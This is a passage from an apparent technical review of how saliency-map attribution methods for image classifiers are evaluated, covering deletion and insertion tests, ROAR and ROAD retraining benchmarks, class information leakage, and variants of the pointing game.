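Picard and colleagues propose computing a separate fill for each model. They start from an image whose spatial frequencies have the average strength found in the dataset, then adjust only the phases to bring the values entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible. If those values reach zero, the logits equal the last layer's biases. The nine networks they tried each gave a visibly different image.

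This fill removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. It also does not depend on the photograph, whereas an image generator might replace a snowy background with more snow. Its main weakness is that the search may stop before finding the best image, as Picard and colleagues acknowledge. A better balance of the two properties also doesn't show that the fill ranks attribution methods more correctly, since no one knows the correct ranking for these networks.

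A simpler proposal is to combine the two scores. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) also found that the ranking of six attribution methods varied with the fill. They introduced the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and it made the rankings more consistent in their tests.

Picard and colleagues then computed SRG for 12 methods with 10 fills and found it as unstable as the separate scores. They attribute the earlier success to a narrower choice of fills, all of which removed relatively little information. The two-pixel model shows why subtraction can't solve the problem in general. If insertion starts from the same fill, ranking a first gives an SRG of 0.05 with black and −0.2 with grey, while ranking b first gives −0.05 with black and 0.2 with grey. Which ranking scores higher still depends on the fill, because in a linear model the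 order that is best for deletion is also best for insertion.

### Mask size and smoothness

Some methods produce a mask instead of a graded map. Nearly all the mask's values are close to 0 or 1, so it marks each pixel as important or unimportant but gives little information about the order within either group. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) argues that insertion favours larger masks. Their method explains video classifiers with two masks, one for the pixels that matter and one for the frames.

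They compare two masks that cover fractions a₁ and a₂ of the video. The larger contains the smaller, and both rank the shared pixels in the same order. Restoring the smaller mask raises the probability, which then stays level until the whole video is back. Restoring the rest of the larger mask makes it go on rising, at a rate of at least σ. The two curves enclose at least a triangle, so the larger mask's lead in insertion score is at least

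½ · σ · (a₂ − a₁)².

If the masks cover 10% and 50% of the video and σ is 0.5, the lead is at least 0.04. For deletion, Vasu and colleagues prove that the two masks tie if the smaller one covers enough evidence to lower the probability to its minimum.

The proof is a weaker criticism than it seems. The larger mask scores better only because its extra pixels raise the probability, and an evaluator could reasonably want to reward that. The assumptions are also hard to reconcile. The smaller mask's curve has to stay level while the evaluator restores the remaining pixels, even though these include the extra pixels that make the larger mask's curve rise. Vasu and colleagues concede that no real method meets the assumptions exactly.

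They therefore also ran an experiment without the strictest assumption, using artificial masks in which a fixed share of the pixels came from the top of a gradient ranking and the rest were random. They enlarged each mask from 5% to 60% of the video.

| Share taken from the gradient ranking | Insertion at 5% | Insertion at 60% | Deletion at 5% | Deletion at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.328 | 0.268 | 0.236 |
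| 50% | 0.303 | 0.444 | 0.252 | 0.224 |
| 90% | 0.314 | 0.505 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

Enlarging the mask improved both scores, but insertion improved more, by 61% in the last row compared with 10% for deletion. This supports the claim that mask size matters more for insertion. However, the larger masks also contain more information, so their advantage may be deserved. In the last row, the small mask picks out 4.5% of the video from the gradient ranking, and the large one picks out 54%.

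On EPIC-Kitchens-55, a collection of kitchen videos, Vasu and colleagues' pixel mask kept 10.3% of the pixels, while STEP, an earlier method, kept 66.1%. With one of the two classifiers they tested, their mask had a better deletion score than STEP (0.10 against 0.23) but a worse insertion score (0.44 against 0.57). They treat deletion as the main measure, which favours their method. That choice may suit someone who wants a short explanation, but someone who wants enough evidence to reproduce the prediction has reason to care about insertion.

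The argument doesn't apply to ordinary saliency maps, which rank every pixel and so have no size in this sense. Their smoothness may matter instead. Deletion removes connected regions if the map is smooth and scattered pixels if it is grainy. Scattered pixels are easier to infer from their neighbours, as Yeh and colleagues noted, but removing them also adds fine noise that may confuse the classifier.

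Without precautions, a map could earn a low deletion score by disrupting the classifier instead of finding its evidence. Schinagl and colleagues tried to prevent this when they designed AHA. They expected that a network trained to rank single pixels would learn to exploit weaknesses of the particular classifier, so during training they rank square regions of varying size and position, and penalise isolated bright pixels.

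### Uninformative maps that score well

Fake-CAM does well on average drop by leaving almost the whole image visible, but it would not do well on deletion or insertion. Its map has nearly the same value everywhere, so it hardly ranks the pixels. The score therefore depends on how the evaluator's software breaks ties, and should be about as good as that of an arbitrary order.

Average drop can also change when the order of the pixels does not. Taking the square root of every value in a map scaled from 0 to 1 makes the map brighter, so more of the image stays visible. This usually improves the average drop but leaves the deletion and insertion scores unchanged. Using both kinds of metric makes cheating harder, because a map then needs both a good pixel order and suitable values to score well.

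Real methods differ in the same way. In Schinagl and colleagues' tests on a vision transformer, ViT-CX had an average drop of 12.5%, compared with 48.7% for MDA. Yet MDA did better on both deletion (0.156 versus 0.175) and insertion (0.611 versus 0.571). MDA may produce darker maps, in which case average drop penalises it more for the scale of its maps than for its choice of pixels.

### Methods that optimise the scores directly

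Fake-CAM was a deliberate decoy, but serious attribution methods now optimise deletion and insertion too. AHA does so through training. The difficulty is that a pixel's place in an order changes in jumps, so small adjustments to the map usually have no effect on the score and give the network nothing to learn from. Schinagl and colleagues replace the strict order with a soft one, in which a region can belong partly to several ranks. Training then takes four steps:

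1. The network produces a map, and the values within each square of a grid are averaged.
2. A soft sorting procedure gives each square a share in each rank.
3. The squares fade out of the image for deletion and into it for insertion, and the classifier runs on 16 stages of each.
4. The network's weights change so as to lower the deletion score and raise the insertion score.

Training AHA took about four and a half hours on four GPUs. It then produces each map in 0.016 seconds, while MDA takes 13.6 seconds because it runs a new search for each image. AHA can also train for three more steps on a given image, which takes half a second.

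| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| AHA | 0.1381 | 0.6112 |
| AHA with three further steps | 0.1215 | 0.6485 |
| TIS | 0.1420 | 0.6381 |
| MDA | 0.1556 | 0.6112 |

The further steps give AHA the best scores on both curves. But they optimise nearly the same quantity that the evaluator then measures, on the same image, so the scores should improve whether or not the map becomes more faithful.

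Subset search optimises the curves without training a network. It divides the image into regions, such as 50 patches of similar colour, and ranks them one at a time. At each step, greedy search tries every remaining region and keeps the one that most improves a combined score. This score rewards a high probability when only the chosen regions are visible and a low one when they are missing. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by setting aside unpromising regions and comparing only the best few.

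Greedy search scored 0.824 for insertion and 0.139 for deletion on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, using a version of CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. PhaseWin came close, at 0.799 and 0.163, with 872 runs of the model per image compared with 1,736 for greedy search. HSIC, the best method that did not search for an order, did much worse, at 0.676 and 0.262.

Gu and colleagues defend the combined score by arguing that an important region should support the prediction when it is present and weaken it when it is absent. That requirement is sensible, and a successful search shows that, with the fill used, adding these regions raises the probability and removing them lowers it. It doesn't show that the model relied on them to the same extent in the intact photograph. Fifty regions can be ordered in more than 10⁶⁴ ways, and a search will favour any order that raises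 the score, including one that does so because of the fill.

Gu and colleagues' mathematical results don't establish how well the combined score measures faithfulness. Greedy search is guaranteed to come reasonably close to the best choice when each region adds less as more regions are chosen. Earlier work on attribution appealed to this guarantee, but Gu and colleagues prove that it doesn't apply to the combined score except in trivial cases. The scores for any set of regions and for all the other regions add up to a constant, so diminishing gains on one side would mean growing gains on the other. Gu and colleagues prove a different guarantee for PhaseWin under extra assumptions, but it concerns only how well the search optimises the score.

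The searches do less well on a metric they did not optimise. Gu and colleagues also report μ-fidelity, a form of the faithfulness correlation. On the same CLIP model, the plain gradient scored 0.188, greedy search 0.174 and PhaseWin 0.172, although the gradient's insertion score was only 0.440. On a second CLIP model, a method called IGOS++ beat both searches. The differences are small and μ-fidelity has its own weaknesses, but the searches' large lead on the deletion and insertion curves doesn't extend to every measure of faithfulness.

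Schinagl and colleagues anticipate the objection that AHA merely fits its own test. The curves don't depend on the map's values, so training on them might produce vague maps. They reply that their soft sorting does use the values, since regions with similar values fade in and out together. This flattens the curves, so they argue that the network learns to separate the regions' values clearly. They also report that AHA does well on MAS and has the best results on ROAD, a deletion test with a more careful fill. This is useful evidence that AHA's performance doesn't depend on one fill, though both tests still alter the image in the order the map gives.

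They also show that AHA's maps match the outlines of objects about as well as MDA's do, and conclude that the maps are not an artefact of the training objective. But matching an outline only shows that a map looks plausible to people. AHA's network also contains DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model, which may let the network find the object with little help from the classifier it is supposed to explain.

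Another of their experiments makes this concern more serious. They took a version of AHA trained to explain one vision transformer, ViT-B/32, and used its maps to explain another, ViT-B/16. Insertion minus deletion fell only from 0.715 to 0.650, still above MDA's 0.624, even though MDA had optimised its maps for ViT-B/16 itself. Schinagl and colleagues see this as a practical advantage and suggest that accurate classifiers tend to rely on similar parts of an object. They may be right, but the result means that a map can score very well without drawing on the model it is meant to explain.

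Schinagl and colleagues' most convincing defence is an experiment with a planted shortcut. They added a small white circle to every training image of sunglasses and trained a new classifier, which then recognised sunglasses with the circle 100% of the time. AHA had been trained to explain the original classifier, on images without the circle. Its first map highlighted the usual features of sunglasses and missed the circle. Over five further steps with the new classifier, the bright area moved to the circle. Here optimising the scores led to the evidence the classifier had learned to use, but the paper shows this in example images and doesn't report how often it works.

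## Can retraining or better filling fix deletion tests?

A model's output can fall during a deletion test because the evidence is gone or because the altered image is unlike the training images. None of the standard fills that Picard and colleagues tested avoids this confound, so other researchers have tried changing the model or looked for fills that disturb it less.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the mean colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered pictures still held most of the information a classifier needs, so the first network's accuracy fell mostly because it had not been trained on pictures like them.

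### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues turned this comparison into a benchmark called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It takes four steps:

1. Train a model and compute a saliency map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
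4. Repeat the training five times and average the results, then do the same for other shares, from 10% to 90%.

Accuracy should fall faster with a better map. Hooker and colleagues ran ROAR with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They included two controls that ignore the model. One is a random choice of pixels, whose score is the random floor, and the other is a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, after the top 90% of pixels are removed, so lower is better.

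| Pixels ranked by | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random choice | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

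The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random choice. Hooker and colleagues write that this held for every share of pixels removed, but in their results Guided Backpropagation did slightly better than random at 10% on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help either. On Birdsnap, removing 90% of the pixels in the order given by a smoothed gradient lowered accuracy only to 65.02%.

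SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad also combine the maps of several noisy copies, but SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared values and VarGrad takes their variance. Both far outperform the random baseline. Hooker and colleagues observed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

### The new model is not the one explained

ROAR computes its maps from one model, then removes the top-ranked pixels and measures the accuracy of new models trained on the altered images. Suppose the original classifier recognised cows by the grass. A faithful map ranks the grass first, and ROAR removes it. The new model can then learn to recognise the cow itself, so its accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a bad score.

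Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem of redundant evidence. They expect accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant features are removed, which is one reason for testing several shares. But in the cow example, accuracy drops only when the removal reaches the cow, and a faithful map need not rank the cow highly. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

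Hooker and colleagues support ROAR with an experiment that illustrates the same point. They made artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. When they removed the other 12 features first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but with retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. They treat the first result as a failure of the ordinary deletion test. However, all 16 features share a common noise signal, and a linear model can use the 12 to estimate that noise and subtract it from the 4. The original model therefore did use the 12, so the deletion test was at least partly right about the model, while ROAR correctly showed that those features carried no information about the label.

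A more practical objection is the amount of computation retraining takes. Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered datasets and trained five models on each, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 trainings to compare eight methods, which ruled out ImageNet, so it used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 for this reason. ROAR also gives only one accuracy for a whole dataset, so a doctor can't use it to check the map for a particular scan.

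### The shape of the hole can give away the class

The position of the removed pixels can itself reveal the class, a problem that *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) calls class information leakage. The paper introduces it with the task of saying whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map marks the object, and ROAR covers it with the mean colour. The retrained model can then solve the task perfectly from the position of the blank area.

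They analyse it with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the altered image. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side largely determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class that the altered image adds when the mask is already known, which the test should measure. The second is the information the mask provides by itself. The last is the information the mask adds when the altered image is already known, and it is zero if the mask is visible in that image.

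In the left-or-right task, the class is one bit of information. If the fill is visible, the terms are 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the new model can be perfectly accurate even though the object is gone. If the fill is undetectable, the terms are 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so the new model can only guess.

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a network on the masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full pictures.

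Leakage would also explain a strange result that Hooker and colleagues reported on Birdsnap. They ranked pixels by Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad and trained models on only a tenth of the pixels. Accuracy was 65.36% with the top-ranked tenth and 64.54% with the bottom-ranked tenth, but only about 38% with a random tenth. If only the pixel values mattered, the lowest-ranked pixels should hardly beat a random selection. But unlike a random mask, a mask made from an explanation map can reveal information about the class. This gives the random control an advantage in ROAR and may be why so many methods did worse than random.

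### ROAD and its less visible fill

Rong and colleagues try to reduce the leak by making the removed pixels harder to detect. Their noisy linear imputation sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have the value 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel gets 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method finds all their values together by solving a system of linear equations. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their exact relation to their neighbours.

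The effect is clearest for the smoothed variant of Integrated Gradients whose masks leaked so much. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 after removing the highest-ranked half of the pixels. Accuracy on intact pictures was 84.5%. In the last row, the removed pixels are filled in by a generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of image generator.

| Fill | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
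| Mean colour | 14.7% | 75.0% |
| Noisy linear imputation | 45.6% | 67.5% |
| GAN | 66.6% | 70.7% |

With the mean colour fill, retraining raises accuracy by 60 points, so the original model's accuracy is a poor measure of how much evidence was lost. With the linear fill, retraining raises it by only 22 points. The linear fill also gives the lowest accuracy after retraining, even though it adds smooth content where the mean colour leaves blanks. This fits the leakage explanation, because the retrained model can no longer easily detect the mask.

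The new fill also made the two orders of removal agree more closely. For eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the MoRF and LeRF results rose from −0.01 to 0.61 with retraining and from 0.01 to 0.58 without it. Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 for MoRF and 0.94 for LeRF. Rong and colleagues concluded that they could skip retraining, and called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

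ROAD did less well on Food-101. The rankings with and without retraining still agreed, at 0.81 for both MoRF and LeRF. But without retraining, the correlation between the MoRF and LeRF rankings fell from 0.32 with the mean colour to −0.03 with the linear fill. Rong and colleagues call this a slight decrease, though it leaves no agreement. They point out that the methods' curves were very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, because the two orders may test different qualities. Both points are reasonable, but the second also weakens the case for ROAD on CIFAR-10, which rests largely on improved agreement between the orders.

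### Blurring a map improves its score

Song, Cha and Seo tested both benchmarks most directly in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; revised version presented in 2026). They blurred saliency maps with a standard filter that uses neither the model nor the image, so it can't add information about the model to a map. Blurring still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. Another filter, which replaces each value with the highest one nearby, did almost as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had already reported in 2021 that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's.

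Song and colleagues trace the effect to the shape of the removed area. They removed half of each picture in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs, and retrained the model. Accuracy was 71.0% when they removed scattered random pixels but only 28.2% when they removed one random rectangle, and neither choice depended on the model. ROAR's random baseline therefore depends on how the removed pixels are grouped, and Hooker and colleagues used scattered ones. This makes the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared harder to interpret, because removing a connected region lowers accuracy more, even when the region is chosen at random.

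ROAD's fill does not solve this problem and may add to it. Averaging neighbouring pixels restores an isolated missing pixel quite well but cannot restore the middle of a large hole, so maps that group their important pixels have an advantage. This may have helped AHA in its ROAD test, since AHA's training discourages isolated bright pixels.

Song and colleagues' blurring experiment is weaker evidence than their results with rectangles, because some of the blurred maps may really have ranked the pixels better. A filter can't add information to a map, but it can remove noise and so make the existing information easier to use. Song and colleagues do not recommend abandoning either benchmark, but they advise evaluators to report how smooth each method's maps are alongside its score.

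### Preparing one model for missing regions

Leakage arises in ROAR because the new models train on masks made from the maps. An evaluator can avoid this by training on random masks instead. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) briefly fine-tunes the trained classifier on images with randomly removed pixels, up to a fixed share of the image, and uses this one model to test every attribution method. During the test, it removes only a random selection of the top-ranked pixels, and never more than the share used in training. If the limit is 1,000 pixels and a map marks 5,000 as important, the evaluator removes at most 1,000 of them.

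To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues created maps with a known correct order by replacing increasing portions of one method's maps with noise. They assumed that more noise makes a map worse. The table shows how well four tests recovered that order when removing important pixels. The signs are reversed from the original figures, so 1 means the correct order and −1 the reverse. Partial removal is F-Fidelity without the additional training and the fixed limit.

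| Maps and dataset | Ordinary deletion | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity is best or joint best in every row. But partial removal alone gives a perfect order in three of the four rows, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer pixels. The extra training clearly matters only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, where F-Fidelity still reaches only 0.60. The comparison does not include ROAD.

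ROAR ranked noisier Grad-CAM maps above smoother ones. Song and colleagues found the opposite, that smoother maps ranked higher, although their results for Grad-CAM were inconclusive. Zheng and colleagues suspect that leakage, and perhaps poor convergence in training, caused ROAR's result. Leakage could produce this reversal because noise would break up the informative shape of a Grad-CAM mask.

Detecting noise in one method's maps is also easier than comparing two methods that make different mistakes. The adapted model is still not quite the model that the maps explain.

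### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, avoid that last problem by using the adapted model to compute the maps as well as to test them. They divide each image into 16 patches and fine-tune the classifier with one random patch blanked out in half of the training images. To compute their in-domain single-deletion score, they blank out each patch in turn, record how far the target logit drops, and sum the map's values within that patch. The score is the rank correlation between the logit drops and the patch sums, averaged over the test images. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the class, so the mask cannot leak class information.

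The extra training changed ResNet-50 only slightly. Its accuracy rose from 76.12% to 76.92% on intact images and from 41.94% to 53.97% with the most damaging patch missing. The probabilities it gave to the correct class differed from the original model's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The model's owner would have to deploy the adapted model for the evaluation to apply exactly.

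Hesse and colleagues ranked 23 attribution methods. Among those that work on an ordinary ResNet-50, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over random baseline images came first, with a score of only 0.25. Grad-CAM also did quite well. SmoothGrad lowered the scores, as it had in ROAR. But taking absolute values, which gives the same ranking as squaring, hurt the better methods here, although it had helped in ROAR.

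The ranking of explanation methods depended little on the fill when the model had extra training for each one. Rankings with a constant fill had correlations of 0.96 or more with those from two other fills, a clear advantage over ordinary deletion. However, the extra training changed the ranking moderately, with a correlation of 0.89 between the adapted model and the unadapted model on the same test. Grad-CAM-type methods ranked highest on the unadapted model and Integrated Gradients on the adapted one, so the extra training can affect which method wins.

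BagNet-33 scored 0.797, far above any method on ResNet-50. It classifies an image by adding up evidence from small, separate pieces, so its maps can predict the effect of deleting a single patch unusually well. However, its accuracy was lower, at 68.37%. Hesse and colleagues found more generally that models with higher accuracy tended to have lower scores.

The score's main weakness is that it treats the effect of deleting one patch as the right answer, so it could rate both dogs in the earlier example as unimportant. Occlusion with the same 16 patches would get a perfect score because it performs the same calculation. Hesse and colleagues accept this as a necessary simplification, arguing that there is no single correct answer to how simple an explanation should be. The test also does not assess the order of pixels within a patch. With 64 patches, most methods scored between 0 and 0.06.

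These designs need random masks. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, also train a classifier on masked and unmasked images, but they train the network that generates the masks along with it. They fill the hidden areas with noise that matches the image's average and spread, so that the classifier adapts to this fill. They aim to produce explanations, which they evaluate with deletion and insertion curves. But because the masks depend on the image, the two networks could learn to encode the class in the mask's shape, and good curves would not rule this out.

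### Leaving patches out altogether

With a vision transformer, an evaluator can leave patches out instead of filling them. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) recommends this after examining the effects of blacking out pixels. Blacking out pixels shifted the outputs towards unrelated classes, and the models made poorer use of the parts that remained visible. LIME's explanations were inconsistent and no better than random ones. Leaving out patches reduced these problems substantially.

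*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further, claiming that discarding patches causes no such bias. It supports this with example images that vision transformers still classified correctly with patches missing, while ResNet-50 mistook the masked versions for other plausible classes. A few examples can't establish that the bias is gone. A transformer trained only on complete images may still respond oddly to an incomplete one, and the positions of the remaining patches still reveal the shape of the removed region. Convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 also can't use this technique, because they need a full grid of pixels.

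### Does inpainting remove evidence or restore it?

Inpainting uses an image generator to fill a hole with realistic content. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the GAN fill was the hardest to detect and came closest to removing the confound, since retraining raised accuracy by only about 4 points. But Rong and colleagues advise against it, partly because the generator added false details, such as new patterns on a dog's body, and produced artefacts when 90% of the pixels were missing. The more natural images also did not make the rankings more consistent. Without retraining, agreement between MoRF and LeRF was −0.07 on CIFAR-10 and −0.44 on Food-101.

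Inpainting still has a principled argument in its favor. Covert and colleagues argue that the only way to remove a feature consistently with the standard axioms of probability is to average the model's output over the values the feature could have, given everything still visible. A good generator supplies samples of those values.

A generated fill can hide the model's reliance on a removed part when the visible part determines what was there. Suppose that two pixels always have the same value and a model uses only the first. When the evaluator removes the first pixel, a perfect generator copies its value from the second, and the output does not change. A map that correctly marks the first pixel then gets no credit. A constant fill would have revealed that the model relied on that pixel.

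Something similar can happen in a photograph if the generator paints a cow's head back onto its body. The unchanged output correctly shows that the head added little to what the rest of the picture implied, but not whether the classifier was using the head.

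## What does the pointing game measure?

The pointing game compares a map with a human annotation without altering the image, so it avoids the problems with fills and retraining. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the game to test how well its attribution method picks out one kind of object in a crowded scene.

### The original rules

The evaluator takes a category that is present in a photograph, such as "dog", and produces a map for it, whether or not the classifier would have named it. If the map's highest point lies on any of the annotated dogs, it counts as a hit, and otherwise as a miss. For each category,

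accuracy = hits / (hits + misses),

and the final score is the average over all categories.

Zhang and colleagues extended each annotation by a 15-pixel margin to be fair to class activation mapping (CAM), whose maps were only 7 cells across on the shorter side. The images measured 224 pixels on that side, so each cell was 32 pixels wide, about twice the margin. The margin matters most for small objects, since it turns a box of 20 by 20 pixels into one of 50 by 50, with more than six times the area.

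"Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" used 4,952 test images from PASCAL VOC 2007, where objects are marked with boxes, and about 40,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, where they are marked with outlines. Because the game is easy when one large object fills the picture, the paper also reports a score for difficult images, in which the target category covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other category is present.

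Small technical choices can change a pointing game score. The tolerance is an adjustable setting in Facebook Research's public implementation, *pointing game*. In the supplement to *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) reported scores slightly different from those of Zhang and colleagues because they resized every image to a square. Their maps could have several equally high points, so they averaged the result over those points.

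Averaging over categories can distort results on small samples. Sagemüller and Verdier (2022), in *Ablation Path Saliency*, found that the software they used counted any category missing from their sample as 0% correct. Grad-CAM scored 48.9% on their first 100 COCO images and 57.1% on the first 1,000. They attribute the difference mainly to this rule.

### A point in the centre scores well

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so Zhang and colleagues included a control that always points at the centre of the image. It scored 69.5% on VOC and 27.7% on COCO, and 42.6% and 19.4% on the difficult images in each set. LRP, applied to an older network called CNN-S, scored 68.1% on VOC, lower than the control.

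Petsiuk and colleagues were early users of the game. They compared RISE with published results for other methods, but their table has no row for the centre baseline. The table below adds that row, using figures from Zhang and colleagues. The game was made to test Excitation Backprop, which passes credit back through the network along positive weights only. Its contrastive version subtracts the map for "not this class".

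| Accuracy in % | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| Gradient | 76.0 | 65.8 | 37.1 | 30.4 |
| Excitation Backprop | 76.9 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 46.8 |
| Contrastive version | 80.0 | 89.2 | 49.6 | 57.4 |
| CAM | – | 90.6 | – | 58.4 |
| RISE | 87.3 | 88.9 | 50.7 | 55.6 |

RISE leads on VGG-16 and comes third on ResNet-50. The gradient scores 65.8%, which is lower than the score for the centre in the added row. COCO is the more informative test because its objects are smaller and less central, so the best methods can beat the control by a wider margin.

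A map's score can also improve only because its highest point moves towards the centre of the picture. Sagemüller and Verdier's method smooths its maps, which sometimes pushed the highest point to the edge. They multiplied the maps by a window that suppresses the edges, and accuracy on 100 VOC images rose from 52.4% to 76.4%. Always pointing at the centre scored 71.4% on the same images. The window corrected a fault in their maps, but it contains no information about the classifier and would favour central objects regardless of what the classifier had used.

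### Counting the whole map

The original game ignores everything except one point. *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced the energy-based pointing game, which uses all the map's values:

energy score = (sum of the values inside the box) / (sum of all the values).

The two versions of the pointing game can give the same method very different scores. *G-CAME* (2023) tested maps for object detectors, which are models that draw boxes around the objects they find. For D-RISE, an adaptation of RISE, the highest point fell inside the correct box 86% of the time, but only 18.4% of the maps' total value was inside it. G-CAME, the paper's own method, scored 98% and more than 65% on the same two measures.

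D-RISE's low energy score suggests diffuse maps, but the energy score also changes when a constant is added to every value in a map. Suppose a box covers 20 of an image's 100 cells, and a map assigns 1 to each cell inside the box and 0 to the rest. The energy score is 100%. If 0.5 is added to every cell, the score falls to 30 / 70, or 43%, although the ranking of the cells and the differences between them are unchanged. RISE-type maps are prone to this because their values are average outputs, which are rarely zero even for an irrelevant pixel. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) first rescales each map so that its values run from 0 to 1, which removes the effect of an added constant.

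That paper gives the Score-CAM method an energy score of 51.14% on 1,000 ImageNet images, whereas *Score-CAM* reported more than 60%. *IS-CAM* (2020) gives it 43.07% on VGG-16 with a different set of 2,000 images. *IS-CAM* compared six CAM methods on three networks, and on each network their scores were within 0.8 percentage points of each other. The set-up therefore affected Score-CAM's result far more than the choice between these methods did. A uniform map would score the percentage of the image that the box covers, so it is hard to tell whether 43% is good without knowing that percentage.

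A box also includes whatever surrounds the object, so a map that highlights the grass between a cow's legs gets full credit. *Score-CAM* acknowledges that outlines would be more accurate.

### Thresholds and overlap

Another way to make the game stricter is to test a region instead of a point. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, thought the original game too forgiving and counted all the points above a threshold. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the evaluator keeps the highest-valued pixels that together hold a given share of the map's total. The result is a hit only if all of these pixels lie inside the box, so a single bright spot outside it can turn a hit into a miss. Repeating this for different shares gives a curve, and the area under it is the score.

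None of these versions requires the map to cover the object, but intersection over union (IoU) does. IoU divides the area shared by the map's region and the annotation by the total area they cover. If the region has 300 pixels, the annotation has 400, and they share 200, the IoU is 200 / (300 + 400 − 200) = 0.4.

Weakly supervised localisation uses IoU to test whether a classifier trained without boxes can locate objects. The evaluator keeps the pixels above a threshold, often 20% of the map's maximum, draws a box around the largest connected region, and compares it with the annotated box. Zhang and colleagues ran this kind of test on ImageNet, with a threshold tuned for each method and a required IoU of 0.5. The ordinary version of Excitation Backprop had an error rate of 38.7% and the contrastive version 57.0%, although the contrastive version had done better in the pointing game.

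"Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop" explains that the contrastive version of its method usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. If a classifier recognises elephants by their trunks, a faithful map marks the trunk. The pointing game accepts such a map, but IoU penalises it for leaving out the rest of the elephant. IoU is useful for someone who wants to locate objects, but it can be a less fair test of an explanation.

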